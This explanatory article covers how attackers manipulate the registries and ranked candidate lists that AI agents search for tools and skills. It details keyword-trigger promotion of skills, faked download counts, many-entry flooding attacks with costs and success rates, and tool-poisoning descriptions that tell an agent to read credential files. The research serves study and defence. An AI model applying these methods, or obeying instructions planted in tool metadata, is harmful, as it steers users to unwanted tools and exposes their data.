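# Manipulation of the indexes and candidate lists that AI agents use to find tools and sources

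## What is a discovery index, and how does an agent use the list it returns?

An AI agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop. The model chooses a step, the program carries it out through an outside tool or service, and the model uses the result to choose the next step. Developers of early agents connected a handful of tools by hand. Many agents now look for more tools while they work by searching a discovery index, a catalogue of tools, sources, products or other agents. A third party usually runs the index. The agent sends a query and receives a short ranked list, the candidate list. Each record in the catalogue is called an entry and contains a name, a description and a pointer to the thing described. An index that takes its entries from publishers is a registry.

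The agent can choose only from the candidate list, and it has little information about the entries beyond what their publishers wrote. Anyone who wants to steer the agent, meaning to change its choice without the user's knowledge, can try to exploit both limits.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an agent to turn a folder of PDF invoices into a spreadsheet, but none of the agent's tools can read a PDF. *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises internet protocols, treats discovery as one more action in the agent's loop. When the agent finds its current tools insufficient, it queries a discovery source and adds the returned references to its working set.

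In the invoice case, the model writes a query such as "extract tables from PDF invoices". The index converts the query into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares it with the embeddings of its entries, which it computed when the entries were added. It then sorts the entries by similarity score and returns the top k, where k is a small number such as 5 or 10. This step is called retrieval. In the next step, selection, the model reads the names and descriptions of the k entries and either picks one or rejects them all and tries something else. The program then installs or calls the chosen tool, often with access to the user's files and credentials, and the tool's output goes back into the loop.

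Agents find skills in the same way, except that they load them in two stages. A skill is a package of instructions and files, headed by a file named SKILL.md, that an agent loads to do a particular kind of task. According to *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (Saha, Faghih and Feizi, 2026), the agent first sees only the skill's name and description, and loads the full instructions once it has decided that the skill fits. This saves room in the model's prompt, but it also means that the agent bases its decision on two fields that the publisher filled in.

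The index computes a score from an entry's metadata (its text, mainly the name and description) during retrieval, and a language model reads that metadata during selection. Text can score well without reading well. Saha and colleagues append a string of loosely related keywords to attack retrieval and a confident sentence to attack selection.

### Embeddings, cosine similarity and the top k

An embedding model turns a text into several hundred numbers or more, and its training places texts of similar meaning close together. Indexes commonly measure closeness by the angle between two embeddings. For a query $q$ and an entry $e$ the cosine similarity is

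$$\cos(q,e)=\frac{q\cdot e}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert}$$

The similarity score is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, divided by the product of both embeddings' lengths. It is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the invented example below, each embedding has three numbers instead of hundreds and a length of 5, so the divisor is always 25.

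| Text | Embedding | Cosine with the query |
|---|---|---|
| Query: extract tables from PDF invoices | (3, 4, 0) | – |
| Entry: PDF table extractor | (4, 3, 0) | 24/25 = 0.96 |
| Entry: spreadsheet formatter | (0, 4, 3) | 16/25 = 0.64 |
| Entry: invoice mailer | (3, 0, 4) | 9/25 = 0.36 |
| Entry: weather forecast | (0, 0, 5) | 0/25 = 0 |

With k = 2, the agent sees the extractor and the formatter. If the mailer's publisher rewrites its description so that its embedding moves to (4, 4, 2), which has length 6, its cosine rises to 28/30, or 0.93. The mailer then takes second place and the formatter drops off the list, even though the mailer still only sends mail and nobody changed the formatter's entry.

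Working registries add other ingredients to the score. ClawHub is the public skill registry for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026. According to OpenClaw's *HTTP API*, the registry's technical reference, its search combines embedding similarity with a bonus for exact word matches in an entry's name and a small allowance for popularity. A search for "map" favours a skill named personal-map over one named amap-jsapi-skill, because only personal-map contains "map" as a separate word. Saha and colleagues model the total for a skill $s$ as

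$$S(s,q)=S_{\text{lex}}(s,q)+S_{\text{vec}}(s,q)+0.08\,\log(1+\text{downloads}(s))$$

where the first term stands for word matches and the second for embedding similarity. The logarithm flattens popularity a good deal. If it is a natural logarithm, 579 downloads (their estimate of ClawHub's average) add 0.51 to the score, and the 41,665 downloads of the busiest skill in their sample add 0.85. Seventy-two times the downloads earns two thirds more credit. OpenClaw's reference accordingly tells publishers that relevance outweighs popularity, and advises them to put the words people will search for into the display name, summary and tags. That is sensible advice to an honest publisher, and a dishonest one can follow it too.

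### Why an agent does not read the whole catalogue

Agents need a ranking because catalogues are too big for them to read every entry. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, standardises how agents call outside tools. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted 24,135 servers in the official MCP registry on 22 August 2026 and tried to start a random sample of 400, drawn from the packages that run on the user's own machine. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools in total, with a median of 8 per server and a maximum of 300.

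If the whole registry resembled that sample, its working servers would offer about 167,000 tools. At fifty tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads) per description, a model would have to read more than eight million tokens to consider every tool for a single request. The estimate is rough because Afsar's sample came from a slice holding less than a third of the registry, but no plausible correction would reduce the total to an amount a model could sensibly read for every request.

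Even reading the whole registry would not let an agent compare every tool. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, copied all 727 pages of it in August 2026 and found no tool definitions in any of the 72,606 version records, because the registry's format has no place for them. The agent would have to contact every server, and many would not answer. Of the 400 servers Afsar tried, 150 never started, and another 53 failed because they needed credentials, though he tried each server only once and supplied no passwords. A candidate list can therefore contain useless entries even without an attack, which matters when judging what an attack adds.

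### The indexes in use, and their sizes

The official MCP registry is growing fast. Afsar counted 16,548 servers on 14 July 2026, and Afsar's later count implies that about 195 were added each day over the next 39 days. At that rate, the registry would have reached Kraishan's count of 21,643 around 9 August. Several commercial marketplaces list more servers than the official registry. The marketplace figures below come from *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026), which covers seventeen marketplaces.

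*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that ClawHub grew from 33,399 skill listings in March 2026 to 65,175 on 22 June and 68,096 on 14 July. Saha and colleagues give rounded May figures for ClawHub (64,000) and three other skill directories.

| Index | Lists | Entries | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official MCP registry | MCP servers | 24,135 | 22 August 2026 |
| MCP World (Baidu) | MCP servers | 45,340 | published October 2026 |
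| MCP Market | MCP servers | 30,136 | published October 2026 |
| MCP.so | MCP servers | 17,858 | published October 2026 |
| ClawHub | skills | 68,096 | 14 July 2026 |
| skills.sh | skills | about 91,000 | May 2026 |
| SkillsDirectory | skills | about 36,000 | May 2026 |
| LobeHub | skills | about 288,000 | May 2026 |

Adding these numbers together could count the same server or skill more than once, because it can appear in several catalogues and some collections re-host other people's work. For comparison, *@skills* (2026) reports a July crawl that found 56,804 skill directories in 1,133 public code repositories.

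Indexes of agents are at an earlier stage, so there are fewer lists of agents to manipulate so far. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, an agent publishes an agent card, a file at a fixed address on its own host that states its identity, abilities and login requirements. A caller must already know the host to fetch the card. Directories help callers find agents whose hosts they don't know. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares several, including Microsoft's managed directory for companies and AGNTCY, a network of linked directory servers with signed records. Jimenez and colleagues find that search by ability, rather than by name or address, is still rare among such systems and has no standard.

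Agents use web and product search, the oldest of these indexes, to find sources and products to buy, much as they use registries to find tools. Jimenez and colleagues name search engines as one way for an agent to search the open internet, where anyone may offer a service. The process is similar to using a registry, in that the agent sends a query, receives a ranked list and chooses from it. But a search engine gathers pages by crawling the web, so nobody has to submit them.

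### What a listing requires

To publish in the official MCP registry, a developer must prove control of an account or a domain. According to Model Context Protocol's documentation, someone who logs in through GitHub as alice may publish only under names that begin with io.github.alice, and a name based on a company's domain requires proof of control of that domain. Singh and colleagues explain that the registry stores only metadata and leaves the code on existing package sites such as npm and PyPI.

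The proof covers only the server's name, and the publisher writes the description. The registry's launch announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2025) describes the entries as self-reported information that downstream services adapt and deliver to their own users. It relies on the community to flag spam and malicious code. Under the deliberately light moderation policy, moderators may remove a server whose description is marketing copy unrelated to the program behind it, but they will leave low-quality servers and servers that do the same thing as others. An open registry has good reasons for this policy, but it means that publishing twenty near-copies of one server does not in itself break the rules.

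ClawHub requires publishers to have a GitHub account at least one week old, according to a copy of its documentation. A user-written guide from April 2026 quotes an error message with a fourteen-day minimum, so the operators may have tightened the rule. Uploads also go through security checks before publication. According to the OpenClaw documentation, the description in SKILL.md becomes the summary in search results, so readers see the publisher's own wording.

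One publisher may hold many entries. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) examined 6,309 skill listings in July and August 2026 and found an average of 1.7 per publisher on ClawHub and 4.1 on another marketplace, skillsmp. Those averages don't suggest mass flooding, but the study would probably have missed it because it left out skills that nobody installs.

### Five manipulations, and who can carry them out

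Three kinds of attacker matter here: an outside publisher, who has only the ordinary right to submit entries; an intruder, who has broken into the index; and the operator, who runs it. Saha and colleagues assume an outside publisher who writes every word of their own skill and can watch the rankings, but has no access to the registry's servers, other people's entries, the agent's model or the users' queries.

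| Manipulation | Outside publisher | Intruder | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting an entry: raising its rank for chosen queries | Yes, by rewriting its own text | Yes | Yes |
| Flooding: submitting so many entries that they fill the candidate list | Yes, from one account or many | Yes | Yes |
| Persuasive wording: phrasing an entry so that the model prefers it | Yes, in its own entries | Yes, in any entry | Yes, in any entry |
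| Altering a record: changing what an entry says or where it points | Only its own | Any | Any |
| Omitting or reordering entries | Only indirectly, by promotion or flooding | Yes | Yes |

Promotion and flooding affect retrieval, and persuasive wording affects selection. Most experiments study these methods because an outside publisher can use them without breaking into anything. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* that many agent frameworks choose tools by their descriptions or by retrieval results, so attackers can target the documentation.

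Publishers can redirect their own index entries at any time, though altering someone else's takes an intruder. The MCP registry freezes the metadata of each published version, as Model Context Protocol explains, but a new version can carry a new description or address. Kraishan found 370 servers that had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same registry name, about 4 per cent of the servers with more than one version. The protocol does not notify clients that have already installed a server of such a move. Many of the moves were presumably ordinary changes of hosting, but the registry data does not distinguish them from hostile switches. An origin check, which fetches or authenticates an entry's content at the publisher's own domain, repository or key, defends against forged records.

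Omission is harder to notice than anything else in the table because a candidate list doesn't show what was left out. Operators routinely omit entries for good reasons. For example, ClawHub's moderators can hide a skill, and its search can filter out skills with a "suspicious" flag. The same power would let an operator hide a competitor or sell the top place. There can also be more than one operator. Singh and colleagues describe client applications that copy the MCP registry and answer their users from the stored copy. Each service that copies and re-ranks the entries gains an operator's power over its own list.

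### Manipulated lists and malicious code

Manipulating the list is different from hiding malicious code in a listed item, though an attacker may well do both. Registries have hosted malicious skills, and such a skill can reach an agent through a ranking that nobody has manipulated. A tool promoted by manipulation may be safe to run but worse, more expensive or more useful to its publisher than the tool it displaced. A scanner that inspects code for theft or sabotage would correctly find nothing wrong with that tool.

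Whether hidden instructions in a tool's description count as manipulation of the agent's choice depends on what the instructions are. Kraishan uses the usual name for them, tool poisoning, and gives the example of a description with an instruction to read a credential file before doing anything else. That is an attack on the user's data, delivered through the metadata. A hidden instruction to choose this tool over all others is a crude form of persuasive wording, and it counts as manipulation of the choice even when the tool does exactly what its description claims.

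## How can an attacker raise an entry's rank in the index?

An outside publisher can raise an entry's rank only by changing something the index scores, which on ClawHub means the skill's text, name or download count. In May 2026, Saha and colleagues at the University of Maryland measured how much changing the text alone can affect a skill's rank. They appended a twenty-token string, which they call a trigger, to each SKILL.md file and changed nothing else. The trigger is about 1 per cent of the length of an average file.

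### How added text moves an embedding

The whole text of an entry shares one embedding, so any added word can shift it. Let $x$ be the entry's embedding and $q$ the query's, both scaled to length 1, and let $c$ be their cosine similarity. If the added text shifts $x$ by a small amount $d$, the similarity changes by roughly

$$\Delta c \approx d\cdot(q-c\,x)$$

The expression in brackets is the part of the query's direction that the entry's embedding still lacks. The attacker wants words that shift the embedding in that direction. Repeating the entry's content only pushes the embedding further along $x$, which doesn't raise the score, and words that pull it towards some other subject lower the score.

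A small shift in a file's embedding is enough to raise its rank. Suppose the similarity between a short query and a long file is 0.4, an assumed but plausible value. The average gain in the most successful of the Maryland tests, 16.4 per cent, would raise that similarity to 0.466 and shrink the angle between the two embeddings from about 66 degrees to 62.

The trigger words an attacker adds to an entry don't have to make sense. Embedding models learn from ordinary writing, so their training does little to determine where they place a string of unrelated nouns, and some of these strings end up close to the query. Legitimate additions also move embeddings. According to *SkillRep* (2026), which compares ways of representing skills for search, expanding the text of entries improves retrieval, and about half of that gain doesn't require anything specific to the skill. Some of a trigger's effect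 may therefore come from adding almost any text, and a control with twenty random words would show how much.

### How the attacker finds the words

The Maryland team took the top 20 ClawHub skills in each of five categories: email, travel, tax, health and prompt. The target queries were very short, for example the single word "email".

The weaker attacker can see similarity scores but not the inside of the embedding model. This attacker builds the trigger one token at a time by beam search, which keeps several promising partial answers at each step. A small language model proposes 50 possible next tokens. The attacker embeds a version of the file with each token, keeps the four versions that score highest, extends each in 50 ways, and repeats this until the trigger is twenty tokens long. This requires scoring at most 3,850 versions per skill: 50 for the first token and 200 for each of the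 other nineteen.

Running 3,850 trials through a live registry would be awkward because each trial would require publishing a new version. An attacker who knows which embedding model the registry uses can avoid this by paying for access to the same model and running the trials privately. ClawHub's code is public. The developer oolong-tea-2026 read it in March 2026 and reports in *SDO* that the registry used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, one of the three models in the Maryland tests.

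Keeping the embedding model secret may not help a registry much, because an attacker may be able to identify it from search results. *The TellTail of Embeddings* (2026) describes queries optimised for one model at a time, so that a system running that model returns only passages on a chosen topic, in this case Harry Potter. For 14 of 19 candidate models, at least six out of ten such queries filled the entire top 100 with these passages. *SentAttack* (2026) assumes an attacker with less information, who sees only the ranked list, without scores. ClawHub's public search interface does return each result's score, without a login, according to OpenClaw's documentation.

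The stronger attacker in the Maryland tests has a copy of the embedding model and can compute gradients, which estimate how changing each position in the trigger would affect the similarity. The attacker uses them to pick promising token swaps, over 50 rounds and from five starting points. The team could build triggers this way only for two open models from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), bge-base and bge-small, because OpenAI doesn't release its embedding models. The team also scored each trigger on the models it was not built for, to see whether triggers carry over from one model to another.

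### What the triggers gained

The table gives results on OpenAI's model. The win rate is how often a skill with the trigger outscored the same skill without it. For the last three columns, the team ranked each modified skill against the top 20 in its category.

| Model used to build the trigger | Attacker has | Win rate | Average score gain | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
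| No trigger (arithmetic) | – | – | – | 15% | 25% | 50% |
| OpenAI | Scores only | 86.14% | 16.4% | 56% | 65% | 80% |
| bge-base | Scores only | 80.2% | 1.3% | 13.9% | 26.7% | 50.5% |
| bge-small | Scores only | 79.2% | 1.3% | 17.8% | 23.8% | 49.5% |
| bge-base | The model | 84.8% | 3.6% | 23.3% | 28.3% | 60.0% |
| bge-small | The model | 85.7% | 4.0% | 24.1% | 24.1% | 62.1% |

The first row is calculated here rather than taken from the paper. The paper treats each of the 20 skills in a category as the attacker's in turn, so without triggers 3 of them would rank in the top three, 5 in the top five and 10 in the top ten.

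Compared with that baseline, a trigger built on the index's own model nearly quadruples a skill's chance of ranking in the top three and raises its rank by 6.69 places on average. The 80 per cent figure for the top ten overstates the effect, since half the skills would have ranked there without the trigger.

Triggers that a score-only attacker built on the BAAI models achieved next to nothing on OpenAI's. They won about 80 per cent of their pairs, but the win rate counts any improvement, however slight, and a gain of 1.3 per cent rarely carries a skill past a rival. Their placements are what you would expect with no trigger. Triggers from the attacker with gradients carried over somewhat better, with roughly ten extra points in the top ten. (The paper reports those placements twice with slightly different values, so the second digit means little.)

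Triggers built on OpenAI's model raised the score on BAAI's models in fewer than a quarter of cases. Even triggers built on the BAAI models won only 45 to 53 per cent of pairs on those models with scores alone, and 56 to 64 per cent with gradients. These low rates may be only weak evidence that the BAAI models resist triggers, because the models process at most 512 tokens and an average SKILL.md file has about 2,000. A trigger at the end of a long file would be cut off and leave the score unchanged. An attacker could avoid this by moving the trigger to the top.

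The tests are a limited guide to a live registry because they favour the attacker in two ways. Each skill had about 20 rivals, while ClawHub listed some 64,000 skills at the time, so the top ten was much easier to reach in the experiment than it would be in a real search. The queries were also single words. An agent is more likely to search for something like "find unread messages from my accountant", and a trigger built for "email" may help less with that query.

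### Indexes that ignore the body of the file

The attack works only if the index includes the text that the attacker changes. According to oolong-tea-2026, ClawHub embeds the whole SKILL.md file and some accompanying files, up to 12,000 characters. Other designs use much less text. *SkillSeek* (2026) indexes a skill's name, description and four tags, and the ranker in *Comparative Approaches to Agent Retrieval over Large Skill Libraries* (2026) scores only the name and description. A trigger at the end of the body would not affect a skill's rank in either system.

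The attacker would have to put the twenty tokens in the description, where the agent and any moderator can see them. But they make up a much larger share of a short description than of a long file, so they could move the embedding further. SkillSeek first takes the 20 closest entries by cosine similarity, then uses another model to score each entry together with the query, and returns the best five. A string of stray keywords might pass the first stage and fail the second, though that would need testing.

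### What a trigger is worth in downloads

The popularity term in the Maryland team's version of ClawHub's score is 0.08 log(1 + downloads), and oolong-tea-2026 found the same term in the code, with a natural logarithm. Since a trigger raises only the similarity term, its value can be converted into downloads. If the similarity is $v$ and the trigger raises it by a proportion $g$, the effect equals multiplying (1 + downloads) by

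$$m=e^{\,gv/0.08}$$

With an assumed similarity $v$ of 0.4 and a proportional gain $g$ of 0.164, the trigger raises similarity by 0.066, and the download multiplier $m$ is about 2.3. A skill with 579 downloads, the ClawHub average, would rank as though it had about 1,300. The multiplier would be 1.8 if the similarity were 0.3, and 3.4 if it were 0.6. At a similarity of 0.4, a trigger that raises similarity by only 1.3 per cent would improve rank about as much as 7 per cent more downloads.

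The next table compares the options on one scale, again from a starting similarity of 0.4. The slug is the short name in a skill's web address.

| Change to the entry | Added to the score |
|---|---|
| Slug exactly matches the query | 1.40 |
| 20,000 downloads instead of none | 0.79 |
| 579 downloads instead of none | 0.51 |
| Two downloads instead of none | 0.088 |
| Trigger built on the index's own model | 0.066 |
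| One download instead of none | 0.055 |
| Score-only trigger built on another model | 0.005 |

An exact slug match counts for about as much as 21 of the best triggers, and any publisher can choose a slug. In *How I Got 12 Number One Rankings on ClawHub in 5 Days*, Zhang reports renaming 13 video-editing skills and rewriting their descriptions without changing their code, after which 12 ranked first for their target keywords. This is one publisher's account of his own results, but it is consistent with the formula.

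Rankings gained through description text can also disappear quickly. Zhang, in *ClawHub Just Changed Its Search Algorithm*, describes losing ten of those twelve first places overnight after a change to the search code in March 2026. The two entries that stayed first had the keyword in their slugs. He republished the others with a new version number and recovered all ten first places within hours.

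### The average-day and launch-day tests

Saha and colleagues ran two tests with the full score. In the first, which they call the average-day attack, they credited each modified skill with 579 downloads, and the modified skill beat "the baseline" in 74.14 per cent of cases. They don't define the baseline, and how to interpret the result depends on what it was.

If the baseline was the unmodified skill with the same 579 downloads, popularity gives neither version an advantage, and the test adds little to the earlier win rates. If the baseline was the original skill with its real download count, which would suit the purpose of the test better, then some of the wins did not depend on the trigger. In the travel, tax and prompt categories, at least half the originals had fewer than 579 downloads, so a copy credited with 579 would have outscored them even without the trigger. In the email category,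 every original had more than 579, so a copy needed the trigger to win.

The percentage is a little odd for a set of 100 skills, but it fits 43 wins in 58 cases. The placements for gradient-built triggers from bge-small also fit 58 cases, so this test may have used those triggers rather than the stronger ones built on OpenAI's model.

The launch-day test has a clearer set-up. The team collected the 50 newest skills on ClawHub, tracked their downloads for an hour and scored optimised variants that started with no downloads. The variants won 94 per cent of comparisons at launch and 40 per cent an hour later. They were therefore compared with other new skills, probably the unmodified originals, so the test doesn't show that a new skill can overtake an established one. An average skill's 579 downloads give it a lead of 0.51, nearly eight times what the best trigger adds.

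The formula also explains the sudden fall. At a similarity of 0.4, a trigger outweighs one download but not two, so a new skill that gets two downloads in its first hour overtakes a variant that still has none.

### Faked downloads

The same arithmetic makes faked downloads attractive, particularly for a new skill. Two faked downloads add more than the best trigger, and a few hundred bring a new skill level with the average. The early downloads add the most, and going from 579 to 20,000 adds only another 0.28.

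That smaller amount can still decide the order of closely matched entries. *Hijacking trust*, by the security company Silverfort, describes a function in ClawHub's code that let anyone raise a skill's download count without logging in. Silverfort's researchers requested more than 20,000 downloads for a test skill, which rose to the top of its category. When they asked an OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendar tasks, it picked theirs and cited its high score. The agent sees the score as well as the order of the list, so a faked count can affect both which skills are retrieved and which one the agent chooses. ClawHub's developers fixed the function within a day of its being reported in March 2026. O'Reilly, who had earlier pushed a test skill past 4,000 downloads, told The Stack that he had also found no rate limit or check for repeated downloads.

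An attacker can still inflate the download count after such holes are closed. According to Silverfort, ClawHub's normal route counted each user or address once per hour for each skill. One address could therefore add 24 downloads in a day, which would raise a new skill's score by 0.26, or about four triggers' worth. Publishers may not need to download anything themselves. On npm, the main package site for JavaScript, Tenable's *Download pumping* reports that each new version of a test package got about 136 downloads on average, although only the version number had changed. If ClawHub's counter behaved the same way, one such release would add 0.39 to a new skill's score.

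*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) lists inflated ratings, endorsements and downloads as ways to manipulate a marketplace's ranking, so replacing one popularity signal with another would not remove the problem. ClawHub has since adjusted its popularity signal. In May 2026 OpenClaw described downloads as a small, log-scaled part of the ranking, and by June it described popularity as log-scaled and capped, so the formula in the Maryland tests may no longer be in use. A cap limits what an attacker gains from tens of thousands of fake downloads, but unless it is very low, it does not reduce the gain from the first few hundred, which raise the score most.

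## How can a flood of entries push every legitimate one off the list?

Even if an attacker's entry ranks highly, the agent may choose another tool from the candidate list. An attacker who publishes enough entries that closely match a query can fill the whole list. Any tool the agent then picks belongs to the attacker, because the legitimate ones are still in the catalogue but no longer appear on the list.

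### Why a count of publishers proves little

The underlying problem is older than AI agents. Douceur (2002) described it in *The Sybil Attack*, a paper about peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers store files or do calculations for one another. Such a network can guard against a hostile participant by giving the same job to several computers, but this fails if one party runs all of them under different names. Douceur called forging multiple identities a Sybil attack and argued that a large network can't realistically prevent one unless a central authority vouches that each identity belongs to a different party.

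A network without an authority could require every newcomer to pass a test that uses up computing power or storage. An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest acceptable participant could then pass as ten participants. If newcomers take the test at different times, the attacker can use the same computer for each test and create any number of identities. The network could also let existing members vouch for new ones. But if a newcomer needs only five members to vouch for it, an attacker who gets five false identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others.

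A registry is a central authority, but often a weak one for this purpose. One person can open many GitHub accounts, and a minimum account age such as ClawHub's only delays an attacker, who can wait for a hundred accounts to age at the same time.

Flooding may not require false identities. A discovery index ranks entries rather than publishers, so one publisher can fill the list from a single account unless the index limits how many places each publisher can take. An agent that compares five descriptions may then be comparing five offers from the same publisher.

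### Covering many queries with few entries

*ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026) describes a way to fill candidate lists with fairly few entries. The attacker needs an embedding model, which doesn't have to be the one the index uses, and a sample of the requests users are likely to make. The attacker can't see the existing catalogue or any search results.

The method relies on cosine distance, which is 1 minus cosine similarity. An entry *covers* a query if the distance between their embeddings is no greater than a threshold $\delta$. In most of the tests $\delta$ was 0.3, so an entry needed a similarity of at least 0.7. The *quota* $r$ is the number of attacker entries that should cover each query, normally the same as the length of the candidate list, k. The *budget* $B$ is the largest number of entries that the attacker can publish. If $N(q)$ of those entries cover query $q$, the attacker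 looks for the set that maximises

$$\sum_q \min\{r,N(q)\}$$

If the quota is five and eight entries cover a query, that query adds only five to the total. The attacker therefore gains nothing by adding entries for a query that has already met its quota.

If three queries each have a quota of two entries, the attacker has six places to fill and would need six entries if each filled only one place. Suppose instead that candidate entry A covers all three queries, B covers the first two, and C covers only the third. At each step, the attacker adds the entry that covers the most queries still short of their quota.

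| Entry added | Places it fills | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| C | 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Three entries have the same effect as six. Two copies of A would also be enough, but an index that removes duplicates would keep only one. This step-by-step choice is called a greedy method. It doesn't always find the best set, but finding the best one is impractically slow for large problems.

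The attacker first uses a language model to write a large pool of candidates. In each of 1,000 rounds, Jawad and Brunel drew 20 queries at random from a set of 100 and asked GPT-4o-mini for ten tool names and one-sentence descriptions relevant to all 20. This produced 10,000 candidates. Each query appeared in about a fifth of the prompts, so the model wrote about 2,000 candidates from prompts that included it. If each of these has probability $p$ of covering the query, the expected number that cover it is at least $2{,}000\,p$. Even if $p$ is only 1 per cent, that gives at least 20 candidates on average for a quota of five.

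Coverage doesn't guarantee a place on the list, because a legitimate entry might be closer still. The attacker takes every place only when

$$a_k(q)<b_1(q)$$

where $a_k(q)$ is the distance from the query to the attacker's k-th nearest entry and $b_1(q)$ is the distance to the nearest legitimate one. The main catalogue in the tests left plenty of room. For ten kinds of task, the average distance from a query to its nearest legitimate tool ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, so an entry within 0.3 would usually be closer. This is probably because honest publishers describe what their tools do, while the attacker writes descriptions to match what users ask.

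A tighter threshold makes the attack more reliable but requires more entries. At $\delta=0.25$, the attacker used 203 entries and took the whole list for 100 per cent of the queries that reached their quota. That share fell to 94 per cent at 0.3, with 149 entries, and to 15 per cent at 0.6, with 16 entries.

The resulting entries don't look like spam, and a person judging by the names alone might well prefer them to the legitimate ones. Without an attack, the list for a request to schedule language learning and review contained MemoryTool, speak, MixerBox_Translate, Glowing and CourseTool. The flood replaced all five with daily_routine_integration, review_schedule_creator, review_schedule_guide, daily_learning_scheduler and daily_schedule.

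### Tests on a catalogue of 11,759 tools

Jawad and Brunel used two measures. The top-k domination rate is the share of test queries for which every entry on the candidate list belongs to the attacker. The attack success rate is the share of queries for which the agent selects one of the attacker's entries.

They ran the attack on ToolBench, a research catalogue of 11,759 tools, and MetaTool, which has 199. For each catalogue they chose ten tasks, such as validating email addresses or planning routes, and generated 150 queries per task. They used 100 of these to build the attack and held back 50 for testing. The index returned five entries per query, and the agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5-mini.

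The table compares their method with random flooding, which adds entries in the usual format without aiming at any query. It also includes an adapted version of PoisonedRAG, an attack on document search. The adapted version writes one entry for each target query. The attack success column gives the range across the three models.

| Catalogue | Attack | Entries added | Domination | Attack success |
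|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench | Random flooding | 200 | 0% | 0.2–1% |
| ToolBench | PoisonedRAG, adapted | 100 | 82% | 90.9–92.0% |
| ToolBench | ToolFlood | 145 | 91% | 94.6–96.1% |
| MetaTool | Random flooding | 200 | 1.6% | 3.8–4.6% |
| MetaTool | PoisonedRAG, adapted | 100 | 95% | 98.1–98.3% |
| MetaTool | ToolFlood | 171 | 97.2% | 99.0–99.6% |

The position of the added entries matters far more than their number. Random flooding doubled the size of MetaTool but filled the candidate list for fewer than 2 per cent of queries.

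The 145 entries, about 1.2 per cent of ToolBench, appear to be enough to flood only one task, since the figure is an average over ten tasks and each attack had only 100 target queries. Flooding all ten might take around 1,450 entries, or 12 per cent of the catalogue. A program that publishes automatically could still add that many, though a registry's operator would be more likely to notice.

The adapted PoisonedRAG attack did surprisingly well with one entry per query, given that the list has five places. The queries for one task resemble each other, so an entry written for one query is also close to several others. ToolFlood uses this overlap deliberately. It had to fill five places for each of 100 queries, or 500 in total, so each of its 145 entries filled about three and a half places on average.

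Generating the candidates for the attack took about 1,000 calls to GPT-4o-mini and cost roughly 25 US cents at the listed prices. Choosing among them took about ten minutes on a laptop-class processor. If the 25 cents covers only one of the ten tasks, the whole set would still cost under three dollars. Publishing the entries would probably take more effort than writing them.

### Small budgets and wrong guesses

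The first entries have the most effect, because the greedy method begins with those that cover the most queries. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, five entries filled the whole list for 31 per cent of test queries, and the agent chose one of them for 64 per cent. Ten entries filled the list for 61 per cent of queries. With 25, that figure rose to 81 per cent, and the agent chose one of the entries for 93 per cent. Going from 25 entries to 145 increased the share of queries with a filled list by only about ten percentage points.

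The results for small floods are less certain than those for large ones. With 30 entries on ToolBench, Jawad and Brunel report 84 per cent domination when they compare agent models, but an average of only 41 per cent in their task-by-task results. Attack success differs less, at 93 and 79 per cent respectively. With 145 to 149 entries, domination is more consistent, at 91, 86 or 82 per cent depending on the experiment.

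The attack's success also varied widely between tasks. Thirty entries dominated 72 per cent of air-quality queries but only 16 per cent of financial ones. Tasks with few legitimate tools close to the queries were somewhat easier to flood, as expected from the condition for domination, but the evidence for this is weak because there were only ten tasks and the correlation was 0.37.

An attacker may not know how many entries the index returns, so Jawad and Brunel built floods with different quotas and tested each on lists of five and ten entries.

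| Quota | Entries | Domination, list of 5 | Success, list of 5 | Domination, list of 10 | Success, list of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 18% | 70% | 0% | 62% |
| 2 | 59 | 50% | 82% | 12% | 66% |
| 5 | 145 | 82% | 92% | 52% | 80% |
| 10 | 311 | 90% | 93% | 82% | 90% |

If the attacker guesses too high, they have to add some extra entries, but a low guess leaves room for legitimate tools. But an attacker who only wants the agent to choose their tools doesn't need to hide every competitor. The 28 entries with a quota of one won 62 per cent of choices from a list of ten, even though they never filled it.

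The quota also affects where the entries go. The 28 entries built for a quota of one dominated 18 per cent of the five-place lists, while the first 25 built for a quota of five dominated 81 per cent. The greedy method spreads entries thinly when the quota is one, because it drops each query as soon as a single entry covers it, whereas with a quota of five it keeps adding entries where the queries are densest.

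### Why the flood carries over to other embedding models

An attacker has much less need to know the index's embedding model here than with the keyword triggers that Saha and colleagues tested on ClawHub skills. Jawad and Brunel built floods of 30 entries with one model and tested them on others. When they used MiniLM, a small free model with 22 million parameters, domination was 78 per cent on Cohere's embedding model, 87 per cent on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, and 73 per cent on a model trained to match queries with tools. Building the flood with OpenAI's much stronger model gave slightly lower figures of 74, 86 and 69 per cent.

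This is probably because these entries are ordinary sentences about the query's subject. Any good embedding model should place them near the query, whereas a string of unrelated keywords depends on the quirks of one model. The flood is also harder to fix by changing models, because an index that stopped placing relevant descriptions near queries would be useless to honest publishers too.

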